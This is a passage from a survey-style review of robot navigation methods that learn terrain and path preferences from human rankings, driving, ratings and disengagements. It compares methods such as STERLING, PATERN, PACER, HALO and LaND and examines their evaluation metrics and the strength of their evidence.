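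The researchers also drove a robot on seven routes at two sites that were not in the training data. On the four routes where they could compare, the robot needed two interventions with the long-range map and 14 without it. Its paths were 5.5% longer than a human operator's with the map and 13.9% longer without it. Without the map, it climbed a levee and came dangerously close to the water on the other side. These results are strong evidence for planning with some kind of overhead map, but the trial did not include the hand-designed map, so it doesn't measure how much learning from human traces contributed. The learned map was also too cautious at the edge of vegetation. On one route, the robot drove 220 m, while the human operator cut through light woodland and drove 195 m.

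Viswanath and colleagues say their benchmark measures agreement with what people do, and concede that "driven routes reflect habit and familiarity as well as terrain". The same reservation applies to PATH-Net, whose operators each drove the same hillside 15 times and may have settled on a favourite route early on. It is a bigger problem with public GPS traces, because drivers can follow one another's tracks for years. The researchers treat a busy corridor as weak evidence that people prefer it to the quiet alternative, since it may have better ground or may be the route that most people know.

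## Terrain preferences learned from comparisons and applied to unfamiliar ground

The routes operators drive reflect both preference and habit, so some researchers ask operators directly. PATH-Net's questionnaire covers general attitudes to speed and safety. A narrower question is whether the operator would rather send the robot over grass or gravel. Operators can answer this in seconds, without anyone driving over either surface. However, they can rank only the ground they are shown, and a robot working outdoors soon encounters other kinds.

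### From a ranking to a cost

In *STERLING* (Karnan, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a network first learns to tell kinds of ground apart without labels, and then an operator ranks them.

For the first step, the team steered a four-legged robot over eight kinds of ground on a university campus in Austin, Texas, including pavement, grass, mulch and loose marble rocks. They cut the camera images into half-metre patches and matched each patch with what the robot's motion, joint and foot sensors recorded when it walked over that spot. The network turns each patch into a list of numbers, its features. Training makes the features of a spot similar across images taken from different distances, and also similar to the features of the sensor recordings from that spot. A network could meet both goals by giving every patch identical features, so training also penalises features that barely vary between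 patches or that duplicate one another.

Touch helps because appearances can mislead. For example, fallen leaves can make a pavement, a lawn and a forest path look alike in camera images, but the robot's legs respond differently to each.

In the second step, a clustering algorithm groups patches with similar features, and the operator looks at samples from each group and ranks the groups. A small network then learns a utility $u$ that is higher for better-ranked ground, and the cost is

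$$C = e^{-u}$$

The ranking determines the order of the costs but not their sizes. Suppose the operator ranks pavement above grass and grass above rocks. Utilities of 2, 1 and 0 fit that ranking and give costs of 0.14, 0.37 and 1. Utilities of 4, 1 and 0 fit it equally well, but the cost of pavement drops to 0.02. A planner that adds up terrain cost would accept a detour on pavement up to 2.7 times as long as the route over grass in the first case, and up to 20 times as long in the second. Karnan and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity but found that the method works well in practice.

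The robot ran five trials at each of six places on the campus. A trial failed if the robot missed the goal or stepped on ground that the operator ranked below everything on the operator's own route. The robot passed every trial, as did a version trained on terrain labels. At one site, the operator then ranked grass equal to pavement, and the robot passed all five trials under the new ranking using the same terrain features. A rival system that rates terrain by its bumpiness passed every trial at that site under the first ranking but none under the second, because it cannot take the operator's view of grass into account.

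These closed-loop tests had a strict pass mark and are good evidence that the ranking controls where the robot walks. They are much weaker evidence about unfamiliar ground. The trials took place on the campus where the team had collected its data, all eight kinds of ground were in the training set, and the operator was the paper's first author. The robot also walked a three-mile trail with two manual interventions and went round a puddle, which was new to it. Nobody had ranked puddles, so this may have been luck. In his dissertation, Karnan notes that STERLING needs a stated preference for every terrain the robot has observed, and that it does not determine a preference for ground that looks new.

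### Ground that feels familiar

*Wait, That Feels Familiar* (Karnan, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduces PATERN, which gives new-looking ground the rank of known ground that felt similar to the robot. One network estimates the ground's utility from camera images and another from how the ground feels. The two estimates roughly agree on known ground, so a large difference between them is a sign that the robot is on ground its camera network hasn't learned.

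Suppose an operator has ranked concrete, grass and marble rocks, in that order, and the robot now walks onto unfamiliar pebble pavement. PATERN groups the new sensor readings and measures their distance from the readings for each known terrain in an eight-dimensional feature space. If the nearest known terrain is within a distance of 1.0, the new ground gets the same rank. This cutoff equals the margin by which training tries to separate different terrains. With distances of 0.4 to concrete, 1.3 to grass and 2.2 to rocks, the pebbles would get the rank of concrete. If the nearest terrain were 1.4 away, they would get no rank.

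The system then retrains the camera network on images of the pebbles with their new rank, because the planner has to assess ground by its appearance before the robot reaches it.

The team trained PATERN on the three known terrains in sunshine and tested it at three campus sites. The first site had no new terrain, and the robot's paths there had an average Hausdorff distance of 0.54 from a human operator's path. At the other two sites the original system had problems, so the team let it adapt and tested it again, running five trials each time.

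| Site and conditions | Hausdorff distance before | Hausdorff distance after | Path that respected the ranking, before | Path that respected the ranking, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pebble pavement, day | 2.31 | 0.56 | 94.1% | 100% |
| Pebble pavement, night | 2.29 | 1.10 | 71.6% | 98.2% |
| Bushes and tree shadows, day | 2.31 | 0.86 | 81.3% | 100% |
| Bushes and tree shadows, night | 5.76 | 0.76 | 100% | 100% |

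In the last row, the robot followed the ranking perfectly before it adapted but ended up far from the human path. It probably stayed on approved ground without reaching the goal. Karnan and colleagues mention this as a weakness of both measures.

The night results are perhaps the most convincing. Concrete looks different in the dark but feels the same, so the operator has no reason to like it less. A system trained only in daylight, on the operator's preferences for all the terrains including the new ones, had a Hausdorff distance of 0.76 at the last site by day and 6.75 by night.

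However, the team adapted PATERN separately for each test site, using data collected there beforehand. The trials show that a robot can adapt to a place after an earlier visit without further input from the operator, but not how it would behave on first arriving somewhere new. The team also tested the robot on a three-mile trail after adding about five minutes of data on dirt, bushes and mulch, and it needed one intervention in about an hour.

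Similarity in feel is a poor guide to an operator's preferences when the reason for them has nothing to do with how the ground feels. Karnan and colleagues give flower beds as an example of ground that operators want to protect. A bed of soft soil may feel much like a lawn. PATERN would then rank it with grass, and the robot would cross it whenever the way round was long enough. A newly seeded verge or a neighbour's drive raises the same problem. Some dangers cannot be felt in time, since ice on a pond can feel like firm pavement until it breaks. The robot also has to walk on ground to feel it, so it will have trampled some of the flowers before PATERN ranks the bed.

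None of the short trials was designed to test a case like this. The team accepts that only the operator can reveal their true preference, and presents PATERN as a fallback for when nobody is available to ask. They also note that walking on unknown ground may be unsafe.

### Changing preferences without retraining

In *PACER*, Mao, Warnell and colleagues (2024) trained a network to turn an overhead view of the ground into a cost map that follows the preferences shown in three pairs of small pictures. Each pair has the preferred terrain on top. An operator can express a new preference, such as keeping off the lawn, by swapping the pictures, without retraining the network.

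The network must learn to follow the pictures even when they contradict common sense. It trains first on a sensible ranking, which the paper's first author based on the robot's safety and on social norms such as not trampling lawns. It then trains on shuffled rankings, and finally on images in which artificial textures replace some of the real ground.

On aerial maps of places outside the training data, 82% of the length of PACER's planned paths lay on the most preferred terrain and 10% on the least preferred. For STERLING, the figures were 61% and 27%. PACER did this well only when the pictures showed the terrain in question. With pictures of other terrains, 44% of the path length lay on the least preferred terrain.

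Mao and colleagues also ran 20 robot trials at four campus sites. PACER succeeded in 19, a conventional terrain classifier in 12 and STERLING in 6, although STERLING had a perfect record in its own team's trials. All three systems had learned from the four-legged robot's data but had to steer a wheeled robot with a different camera view. In many of STERLING's failures, the robot only grazed ground it should have avoided. STERLING gives each half-metre patch a single cost, even if the patch is half pavement and half grass. The robot trials used only the sensible ranking, so they tested new places and a new robot but not an operator with unusual preferences.

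PACER's pictures give only an order, which leaves the sizes of the costs open, as in STERLING. Mao, Warnell and colleagues (2025), in *Terrain Costmap Generation via Scaled Preference Conditioning*, addressed this with SPACER. The operator clicks on two patches in an image and sets a strength $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, for as many pairs as needed. SPACER treats the strength as a choice probability of $(1+\alpha)/2$ in the Bradley-Terry model, so the gap in cost between the two patches should be

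$$H_2 - H_1 = \ln\frac{1+\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

where $H_1$ is the cost of the preferred patch and $H_2$ the cost of the other. A strength of 0 means that the two should cost the same. A strength of 0.5 gives a gap of 1.10, and 0.9 gives 2.94. At a strength of 1 the formula would require an infinite gap, but training also keeps the costs roughly between 0 and 1, so the finished map follows the formula only approximately. In the team's demonstration, grass and marble rocks got similar costs when the strength was low and sharply different ones when it was high.

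It isn't entirely clear whether the operator's number should rate how strong a preference is or how certain the operator is of it. Mao and colleagues call it the strength of a preference, but they say it expresses certainty when they compare it with earlier work. An operator can be quite certain that pavement is slightly better than gravel. If that operator enters 0.9 to express that certainty, the robot may take a long detour to avoid a minor nuisance.

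SPACER's training used no human preferences. The team generated images by filling random shapes with 12 terrain textures, gave each texture a random cost, and calculated the preference pairs and their strengths from those costs. The network also relies on an image encoder pretrained on a huge number of internet images.

One test used 860 images from RELLIS-3D, a set of off-road photographs with terrain labels. Across three sets of preferences, SPACER's average error was between 0.10 and 0.14 on a cost scale from 0 to 1. PACER's was between 0.14 and 0.17, and a terrain classifier trained on SPACER's artificial images had an error of about 0.3. A classifier trained on RELLIS-3D itself had errors of only 0.03 to 0.04, so training on the local terrain can still reduce error considerably.

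For the other test, the team planned routes on aerial maps of seven places and measured regret, the extra cost of the planned route compared with the best possible one. SPACER had the lowest regret in all three places with ordinary-looking terrain, such as green vegetation, and in two of the four where terrain looked unusual. PACER had the lowest regret in the other two. Some of the differences on unusual terrain were large, with SPACER's regret at 7.5 against PACER's 71.7 in one place, and 25.5 against 6.8 in another.

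The team attributes SPACER's losses to local variation or sensitivity to how training starts. This may be right, but it is hard to check with only four places. The evidence on unfamiliar-looking ground is therefore mixed. The researchers set the costs that defined the best route, and no robot drove any of the routes.

### Counting contradictions

Calculating regret requires a complete map of true costs, and calculating Hausdorff distance requires a human route. An easier check is to ask people to compare pairs of points and count how often the model's output conflicts with their answers. In *W-RIZZ*, Schreiber, Sivakumar and colleagues (2024) adapted a measure from computer vision for this and called it the human disagreement rate.

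The photographs came from a small outdoor robot in snow, tall grass, woodland and semi-urban areas. For each pair of randomly placed points, a rater said which was easier to drive over, or that they were equal. Labelling 24,837 pairs took about three working days, or roughly three and a half seconds a pair. In a third of the pairs, the two points were in different photographs, which stops the model from giving a tree in one picture the same score as grass in another.

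The model gives each point a score from 0 to 1, where higher means easier to cross. Two scores are almost never identical, so the measure needs a threshold $\tau$ for what counts as equal. If the scores differ by $\tau$ or less, the model's verdict is "equal". Otherwise its verdict is that the point with the higher score is easier. Then

$$\text{HDR}_\tau = \frac{\text{pairs on which the verdict differs from the human label}}{\text{all labelled pairs}}$$

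Suppose a path scores 0.90 and the grass beside it 0.55, a gap of 0.35, and the rater called the path easier. At a threshold of 0.25, the model's prediction matches the rater's label. At a threshold of 0.5, the gap counts as "equal", so the pair is an error even though the model put the two points in the right order.

At a threshold of 0.25, the W-RIZZ model contradicted the rater on 12.5% of the pairs it hadn't trained on. It was wrong on 4.4% of the pairs the rater called equal and 27.5% of the unequal pairs. The overall rate is closer to the lower figure because about two thirds of the pairs were equal. The rate for unequal pairs is probably more relevant to a planner that has to choose between routes.

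Schreiber and colleagues also had a robot drive about 20 m through a grove of trees, and it reached the goal in all five trials. A simple laser-based obstacle avoider did the same. The trials show that the scores can steer a robot, but they don't test terrain preferences, because everyone wants to avoid hitting trees.

Despite its name, the measure does not reflect how much people disagree with one another. Estimating how low the rate could reasonably go would require a second set of labels for the same pairs.

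Operators can also supply such labels during a mission. *Do You Know the Way?* (Schreiber and Driggs-Campbell, 2025) describes a robot that stops when its camera image is unlike any it has learned from. The operator labels a pair of points in the new image, then compares the least familiar point in it with a familiar one from an earlier image. Retraining takes a couple of seconds, and then the robot drives on. This would handle the flower bed better than PATERN does, because the operator can mark it as off limits before the robot touches it. However, an operator must be available, and the image must look new enough to make the robot stop.

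### Starting from written comparisons

Schwaiger, Seyser and colleagues (2026), in *From Language Priors to Field Adaptation*, tested how far a model can get before anyone labels local images. They had a language model write 307 comparisons between descriptions of terrain. A vision-language model then placed descriptions and images in the same feature space, so that a picture of asphalt should land near the word. The system keeps 16 reference points in that space, called prototypes, and each has a traversability value $t_k$ between 0 and 1. The score of a piece of ground is

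$$s(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{16} \pi_k(x)\,t_k$$

where $\pi_k(x)$ is the weight of prototype $k$, which is larger the more the ground resembles it. If a patch has a weight of 0.7 on a prototype worth 0.9 and 0.3 on one worth 0.5, it scores 0.78. The written comparisons set the initial values, and image labels can then adjust both the values and the positions of the prototypes.

The team tested the system on 4,965 pairs from the W-RIZZ labels. The table gives the human disagreement rate at three thresholds.

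| Model and training | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.25 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwaiger and colleagues, written comparisons only | 27.0% | 26.3% | 32.3% |
| Schwaiger and colleagues, plus labels from another dataset | 30.9% | 19.9% | 24.1% |
| Schwaiger and colleagues, plus local labels | 17.1% | 12.3% | 21.8% |
| Schreiber and Driggs-Campbell, labels from another dataset | 19.9% | 16.0% | 27.4% |
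| W-RIZZ, local labels | 16.5% | 12.5% | 22.5% |
| Calling every pair equal | 35.0% | 35.0% | 35.0% |

The last row, for a model that sees no differences, follows from the label counts, since the rater called 1,738 of the 4,965 pairs unequal. At the 0.5 threshold, the written comparisons alone give an error rate of 32.3%, only 2.7 percentage points better than that model. Labels from a different outdoor dataset lower the rate to 24.1%. Local labels lower it to 21.8%, about 115 fewer errors than with the other dataset's labels. The local result comes from held-out images in the same dataset as the training labels, so the result with labels from another dataset is the better guide to new places.

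The choice of threshold can change which method looks best. With labels from another dataset, the older system of Schreiber and Driggs-Campbell is ahead at thresholds of 0.1 and 0.25 but behind at 0.5. The error rates at 0.5, including the locally trained model's rate of one fifth, overstate how often a model puts a pair in the wrong order. Training stops pushing two scores apart once they differ by 0.5, so many correctly ordered pairs probably fall just short of the threshold and count as errors.

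The agreement rate measures little beyond ordering, because the rater's labels contain nothing else. Suppose two models both score a track at 0.95, but one scores a ditch at 0.40 and the other at 0. Both sets of scores match the preference of a rater who chooses the track, even at the 0.5 threshold. If a planner uses one minus the score as the penalty for each cell, and driving round the ditch adds 15 cells of track at 0.05 each, the detour adds 0.75. The vehicle drives into the ditch under the first model, where the ditch's penalty is 0.60, but goes round it under the second, where the penalty is 1.

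Every wrong pair also counts the same. Rating shallow mud as highly as firm grass is one error, and so is rating a ditch as highly as a road, although the mud might slow a robot down while the ditch might end its mission. Because the points are random, most pairs involve whatever fills most of the picture, and narrow hazards rarely come up.

Schwaiger and colleagues found a possible case of this when they looked for the words that best described each prototype. After training on local images, prototypes described as asphalt and soil had high traversability values, and those described as a retaining wall and a building had low ones, as they should. But a prototype described as a ditch also had a high value. The description may be wrong, since the same method relabelled one prototype from "sky" to "motorcycle" after training, and the team suspects that its small vision-language model confuses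 some concepts. If the description is right, the overall rate would hardly reveal the problem. Even if 1% of the pairs involved a ditch and the model got them all wrong, that would add only one percentage point. Someone could tag the pairs that involve ditches, drops or water and report them separately with far less work than the original labelling took.

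## Off-road planners trained on minutes of driving or yes-or-no answers

The W-RIZZ labels took about three working days to collect. In *Learning Autonomy*, Nagariya, Filev and colleagues (2025) try to learn an operator's terrain preferences from five to ten minutes of driving by treating every steering command as a choice.

### Steering commands as choices

The operator steers with a joystick while watching a camera image, and the vehicle moves at a constant 1 m/s. The researchers divide the joystick's range into 21 turning rates. Holding each rate for a fixed time produces one trajectory, so the operator always has the same 21 options. Ten times a second, the system labels the trajectory that matches the joystick as chosen and the other 20 as rejected, although the operator doesn't compare all 21 each time.

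Each trajectory gets five numbers, which the researchers call utilities. To calculate four of them, the planner projects the trajectory onto the camera image, where every pixel has a terrain label, and finds the share of its points on mud, rock, water and non-traversable ground such as trees. Grass has no utility of its own, so a trajectory with 10 of its 20 points on mud and 10 on grass has a mud utility of 0.5 and scores zero for the other three. A high utility isn't necessarily good, since a water utility of 1 means the whole trajectory is in water.

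The fifth utility compares how close the trajectories end to a reference path that someone drove earlier:

$$u_5(T_i) = 1 - \frac{d_i - d_{\min}}{d_{\max} - d_{\min}}$$

Here $d_i$ is the distance from the end of trajectory $T_i$ to the nearest waypoint, and $d_{\min}$ and $d_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest of these distances in the set. If three trajectories end 0.5, 1 and 2.5 m from the path, they get 1, 0.75 and 0. They would get the same values if they ended 10.5, 11 and 12.5 m away, so the values show which option is nearest the path but not whether the vehicle has strayed far from it.

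A small neural network compresses the five utilities of each of the 21 trajectories into one number, then passes these numbers through three more layers to give each trajectory a probability. Training raises the probability of the trajectory the operator chose. This is behaviour cloning over a small set of options, and unlike inverse reinforcement learning, it doesn't need to run a planner during training. The network takes 105 numbers as input instead of an image, which is probably why a few minutes of driving are enough to train it.

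### Seven scenarios in a simulator

All the driving took place in the AirSim simulator, with a virtual model of an off-road robot called the Warthog. This includes the operator's demonstrations, which the abstract describes as "real-world". The researchers leave tests on real ground to future work. The simulator also supplied the correct terrain label for every pixel, so the planner was never tested with camera errors such as water labelled as mud.

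The training run lasted about five minutes and gave 2,726 samples, but only ten decisions about terrain. In four, the operator steered round a single patch, and in six, the operator chose between two kinds of ground. The researchers had fixed the order of preference beforehand, with mud first, then rock, water and non-traversable ground. Training included only choices between neighbours in this order, such as mud and rock, so the operator never chose between mud and water.

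The test had seven scenarios with patches of different shapes, and five scenarios combined terrains that are not neighbours in the order. The vehicle made the preferred choice in all seven. The order carried over to combinations nobody had demonstrated, though the network's design makes this less surprising. If the first layer learns to score mud as −1, rock as −2 and water as −3, mud ranks above water without any example of that choice.

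The test patches were in new places, but in the same simulated world and with no new terrains. A fifth kind of ground, such as sand, would need its own utility and new demonstrations, because the planner has no equivalent of PATERN, the method Karnan and colleagues use to rank unfamiliar ground the same as ground that feels similar.

The paper reports one outcome per scenario, with no repeat runs, no comparison with another planner and no definition of failure. Seven successes in seven trials is weak evidence of a high success rate. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives 83.2% as the lower end of the 95% interval for the success rate after 20 successes in 20 trials. The same calculation for seven out of seven gives about 59%. Even that assumes independent trials, and here one trained network drove through all seven scenarios in the same world.

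The test concerns preference, since the vehicle had to take the right terrain as well as arrive. But the "human preference" in the results is the order that the researchers wrote down, which an engineer could have programmed directly. Learning from an operator should add the trade-offs, such as how long a detour over mud is worth taking to avoid rock. The researchers did not compare the planner's path with one that the operator drove through the same scenarios. The constant speed also prevents the vehicle from slowing down for water, as human drivers commonly do.

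Nobody labelled any driving as unsafe. The planner avoids trees because the operator did, and it treats them as another terrain type, measured by the share of a trajectory's points that fall on it. If one of a trajectory's 20 points falls on a tree, the trajectory's non-traversable utility is only 0.05, even though the tree would stop the vehicle.

### Five questions about a camera frame

In *HALO*, Seneviratne, An and colleagues (2025) had raters label about 107,000 frames from 25 scenes in SCAND and about 33,000 frames that the team recorded with a legged robot. SCAND is an existing collection of recordings in which operators remotely drive wheeled and legged robots around a university campus in Austin.

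For each frame, the rater answers five questions about whether the robot can turn left, turn right, slow down or speed up, and whether it is in immediate danger or behaving suboptimally. Each answer carries over until the rater changes it, so the 140,000 frames contain far fewer separate judgements.

HALO then lays out 25 candidate actions, made up of five speeds and five turning rates around what the operator actually did. The probability of each turning rate $\omega$ falls with its distance from the operator's rate $\omega^*$:

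$$P(\omega) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{|\omega - \omega^*|}{\tau}\right)$$

HALO does the same for speed and multiplies the two probabilities. The rater's answers set the temperature $\tau$, which controls the width of the distribution. When the answers favour a direction, HALO picks a temperature that puts at least 95% of the probability on that direction. When they favour none, it raises the temperature, which spreads the probability more evenly.

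Suppose the operator drove straight on, and the alternatives are to turn left or right at 0.5 radians per second. There is a wall on the right, so the rater answers that the robot can turn left but not right. If this sets the temperature to 1 on the left and 0.15 on the right, the probabilities are 61% for straight on, 37% for left and 2% for right, and HALO ranks the actions in that order. (The published formula has a single steering temperature, but the two sides need different ones, or left and right would tie.)

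HALO treats raters' answers about what the robot can do as judgements about what it should do. A rater who says the robot can turn left in an empty square hasn't said that it should. Raters also never compare two actions. HALO's formula ranks 25 actions from one recorded command and a few yes-or-no answers, so much of the ranking reflects the assumption that actions close to the operator's are better.

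### From a ranking to a reward

A neural network learns to give each action a reward $r$ based on the camera image. It projects the path that the robot would follow onto the image, so that it can give more weight to the relevant parts of the scene. The training signal comes from the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices: first the best of all the actions, then the best of those that remain, and so on. The probability of a ranking $\sigma$ of $n$ actions is

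$$P(\sigma) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} \frac{e^{r_{\sigma(j)}}}{\sum_{k=j}^{n} e^{r_{\sigma(k)}}}$$

where $\sigma(j)$ is the action in place $j$. With two actions this is the Bradley-Terry model. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability.

In the wall example, suppose the network starts with rewards of 1 for straight on, 2 for left and 0 for right. The probability that straight on comes first is

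$$\frac{e^1}{e^1 + e^2 + e^0} \approx 0.24$$

and the probability that left then beats right is 0.88. The whole ranking has a probability of 0.22, and the loss is 1.53. Training raises the reward for straight on and lowers the other two, left most of all because it is wrongly in first place. Once the rewards reach 2, 1 and 0, the probability is 0.49 and the loss is 0.72. For 25 actions, one ranking does the work of 300 pairwise comparisons.

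This loss uses only the order of the actions. HALO also multiplies all the scores in a frame by the same factor. The more of the first four questions the rater answered yes to, the larger the factor. It doesn't change the order, so it affects training only through a small extra term that pulls the rewards towards the scores.

If the rater reports danger, the factor turns negative. In the example, with yes answers for turning left and slowing down, the scores would become −0.20, −0.12 and −0.01, and the best action would rank last. Seneviratne and colleagues write that the reference action always ranks highest, so their software presumably departs from the formula for these frames. They also replace the operator's action with a corrective one, usually slower and with a sharp turn, and centre the distribution on that. The network probably learns to avoid danger from this replacement.

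### Arrivals in three places

The team used the learned reward to train a driving policy on the recordings with implicit Q-learning (IQL), which learns from stored data without further driving. They also used the reward to replace the laser-based obstacle cost in the dynamic window approach (DWA), a standard planner that tries out combinations of speed and turning rate.

A wheeled robot absent from the training data then drove in three unfamiliar places: an outdoor crossing, a pavement in low light and an indoor hallway with glass walls. All three had pedestrians, and none was off-road. Each method had ten trials per place, and a trial succeeded if the robot reached the goal without a collision. VANP, the main camera-based comparison method, learns from recordings without human labels. The table gives successes and the average Fréchet distance between the robot's path and a human operator's.

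| Method | Outdoor crossing | Low light | Glass hallway |
|---|---|---|---|
| HALO reward, IQL policy | 8/10, 1.14 m | 9/10, 0.76 m | 8/10, 1.26 m |
| HALO reward, DWA planner | 7/10, 0.89 m | 7/10, 1.57 m | 4/10, 4.18 m |
| VANP | 6/10, 1.22 m | 6/10, 1.68 m | not reported |
| DWA planner with laser | 8/10, 1.68 m | 10/10, 0.68 m | 0/10, 6.78 m |
| Hand-written reward, IQL policy | 5/10, 3.67 m | 1/10, 3.85 m | 0/10, 5.32 m |

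The abstract reports gains of at least 33.3% in success rate and 26.6% in Fréchet distance. Both figures compare HALO with VANP at the outdoor crossing, but they come from different versions of HALO. The IQL version succeeded eight times to VANP's six, a 33.3% gain, but its Fréchet distance was only 6% lower. The 26.6% gain comes from the DWA version, which succeeded seven times. The laser-based planner matched the IQL version's success rate at the crossing and beat it in low light, so "at least" holds only against VANP.

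Two extra arrivals in ten trials could easily be luck. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a paper on automated robot programming, lists 95% intervals for ten trials of 31% to 83% for six successes and 49% to 94% for eight. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) recommends estimating the probability that the system with the lower score is actually better. With its method, which starts by treating all success rates as equally likely, that probability is about 18% for VANP. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, detecting a 20-point difference in success rates takes 57 matched pairs of trials.

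The comparison with the hand-written reward is much stronger. Both policies used IQL. Across the three places, the policy with HALO's reward succeeded in 25 of 30 trials, and the policy with the hand-written reward succeeded in 6. This is good evidence that HALO's reward helps a robot arrive safely, although the team tested only one hand-written formula. The laser-based planner's ten failures in the hallway are a special case because its laser could not detect the glass.

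### Closeness to one human path

Fréchet distance should be the better guide to human preference, since it compares the robot's path $R$ with a path $H$ that a person chose:

$$F(R,H) = \inf_{\alpha,\beta}\ \max_{t \in [0,1]} \left\| R(\alpha(t)) - H(\beta(t)) \right\|$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are schedules for moving along the two paths from start to finish without turning back. The formula uses the schedules that make the largest gap between the two positions as small as possible, which is the shortest-leash idea from the satellite-map benchmark. The schedules can speed up and slow down freely, so a robot that follows the human path exactly at half the speed has a distance of zero, although the HALO paper describes the measure as capturing timing.

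Both schedules must reach the end of their path, so a robot that stops 5 m from where the human finished has a distance of at least 5 m, however well it drove before stopping. The team averaged over all trials, including failed ones. If eight runs have a distance of 0.5 m and two have a distance of 5 m, the average is 1.4 m, the same as for a robot that always arrives but strays by 1.4 m. Part of any advantage in Fréchet distance therefore repeats the difference in success rate. Averaging over successful trials alone would have separated path accuracy from success rate.

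In the low-light trials, the behaviour that the researchers considered more human clearly didn't score better on distance to the human path. They praise the DWA version of HALO for keeping well away from pedestrians and describe the IQL policy as less considerate, but the IQL policy's distance was about half as large. The laser-based planner, which headed straight for the goal, came closest to the human path. Failed trials may explain some of this. HALO's trials mostly show that it can reach the goal, with some weak evidence that its routes resemble one operator's.

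### Labels for danger

HALO labels unsafe behaviour through the fifth question and about 100 short clips that stop just before a collision or other unsafe event. The team added the clips because the SCAND operators nearly always drove well. However, the fifth question combines danger with suboptimal driving, so a yes can mean an imminent crash or just a clumsy turn. The paper doesn't report how many frames raters flagged or how the robot drives without these labels, so it is hard to judge how much the labels helped.

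The robot sometimes avoided an obstacle and then turned back into it once it was out of view. Danger labels on single frames can't do much about this, because the reward network has no memory of obstacles that have left the frame. The robot also seemed not to account for its own width, which the team attributes to training data from robots of different sizes.

### Asking raters to compare paths

The same laboratory later collected direct comparisons for *CHOP* (Seneviratne, An and colleagues, 2026). It showed raters two paths drawn on one camera frame and asked which was safer or more appropriate. Each frame had four candidate paths: the recorded path, a copy rotated left, a copy rotated right, and a path adjusted towards the side that the rater thought the robot should favour. Two of the eight raters judged each scene, and they agreed 79.3% of the time.

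A reward trained on these choices picked the preferred path in 83.0% of comparisons from held-out recordings, where guessing would give 50%. The HALO paper has no such test of agreement with human judgement. However, the held-out recordings came from the same campus collection, and nothing indicates that the team held out any raters. Some of the pairs were probably easy, since a rotated copy of a good path may lead straight into a wall.

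The team also ran 135 trials with a four-legged robot in three indoor settings, using three existing navigation policies. Versions trained to copy the recorded paths reached the goal in 9 of 45 trials. Versions trained on the same frames to copy the preferred paths reached it in 22 of 45, and versions trained with the reward reached it in 25 of 45. The increase from 9 to 22 is good evidence that the raters' choices contained useful information that the recordings lacked, but the further increase to 25 is too small to be good evidence that training with the reward works better.

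Raters in *CHOP* could also answer "both bad", but the team left those answers out of the training data, so the reward was learned without examples in which neither path was good enough.

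## Learning from disengagements and takeovers

An operator who takes the wheel from an automated car rejects what the car is doing without comparing it with anything else, much like a rater who gave one of the "both bad" answers that *CHOP* left unused. Any switch from automated to human control is a disengagement. If the operator steps in and drives on, it is also a takeover, and the recording then contains both the driving that led up to it and the operator's correction. Automated cars produce these recordings anyway, so developers get labels for bad driving without paying raters.

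Takeovers are noisy labels, though. An operator may take over too late, for example by swerving round a parked lorry at the last second because the car didn't move over. The mistake happened several seconds before the takeover, and a model that copies the recording will learn to drive at lorries and then swerve. Another operator may take over needlessly when the car was about to pass the lorry safely, perhaps out of nervousness or to stop at a shop. An inattentive operator may fail to take over when the car passes with a hand's breadth to spare, and the log then shows normal driving. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving While Deployed*, try to correct for late and needless takeovers in data from production cars. Missing takeovers are harder to correct for because nothing in the log marks them.

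### Disengagements in California law

California long used a narrower definition for test vehicles. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* counted a switch out of autonomous mode as a disengagement if the technology failed or safety required the test driver to take control immediately. Companies reported to the state once a year, giving the type of road, who initiated each disengagement and a plain-language account of the cause. Taking over to stop at a shop didn't count, but someone at the company had to judge whether safety had required the other takeovers.

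California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced new rules in April 2026 (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The legal text, *Order to Adopt*, drops the old report. Companies must now report each time a test driver takes over because of a system failure, which means a malfunction that stops the automated system from reliably doing its part of the driving. They must report these failures monthly, with the date, time, coordinates and cause, even if a simulation predicts that the failure would have ended harmlessly. This duty applies from 120 days after the rules took effect. When companies test without a driver, they report immobilised vehicles instead.

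California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" and that they had included precautionary and routine interventions. These interventions also add noise for developers who train on takeovers. But the new reporting rule may also exclude takeovers that reveal a preference. If a test driver takes over because the car, working as designed, passes a lorry more closely than they like, the car hasn't obviously malfunctioned, so the company may not have to report it. Neither the old reports nor the new ones routinely include the car's trajectory, so training on takeovers requires a company's own logs.

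### Predicting disengagements

*LaND* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020) was an early system that learned directly from disengagements. A person with a remote control followed a small wheeled robot along pavements. They disengaged it when it hit an obstacle or drove into the street or a driveway, or was about to do so, then put it back on the pavement. A network learned to predict the probability of a disengagement after each command in a series of steering commands, given a camera image. The robot chose the series whose probabilities had the lowest sum. For example, if going straight gives probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 and bearing left gives 0.1 each time, the sums are 0.7 and 0.3, so the robot bears left.

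The training data covered 17.4 km and 1,926 disengagements, or about one every 9 m. On 2.3 km of pavement that was not in the training data, the robot drove an average of 87.5 m before a disengagement. A version that copied the recorded actions, leaving out the last 2 m before each disengagement, averaged 13.4 m. This is good evidence that the stretches just before disengagements contain information that the rest of the driving lacks. However, the labels were unusually clean, because the operator had three fixed reasons to intervene and plenty of time to react at the robot's average speed of about 3 km/h.

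LaND compares many possible actions before choosing one, which avoids a problem with negative labels that Beck, Littman and Papakipos (2019) had described a year earlier in *ReNeg and Backseat Driver*. A label that marks an action as bad does not show which direction would be better. Suppose the right steering angle is +1, a person has marked −1 as bad, and the network currently steers at −2. Training that simply pushes the network away from −1 moves it towards −3, which is worse. Takeovers also avoid this problem, because the operator's correction shows at least one better way to drive.

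### Looking for a cause

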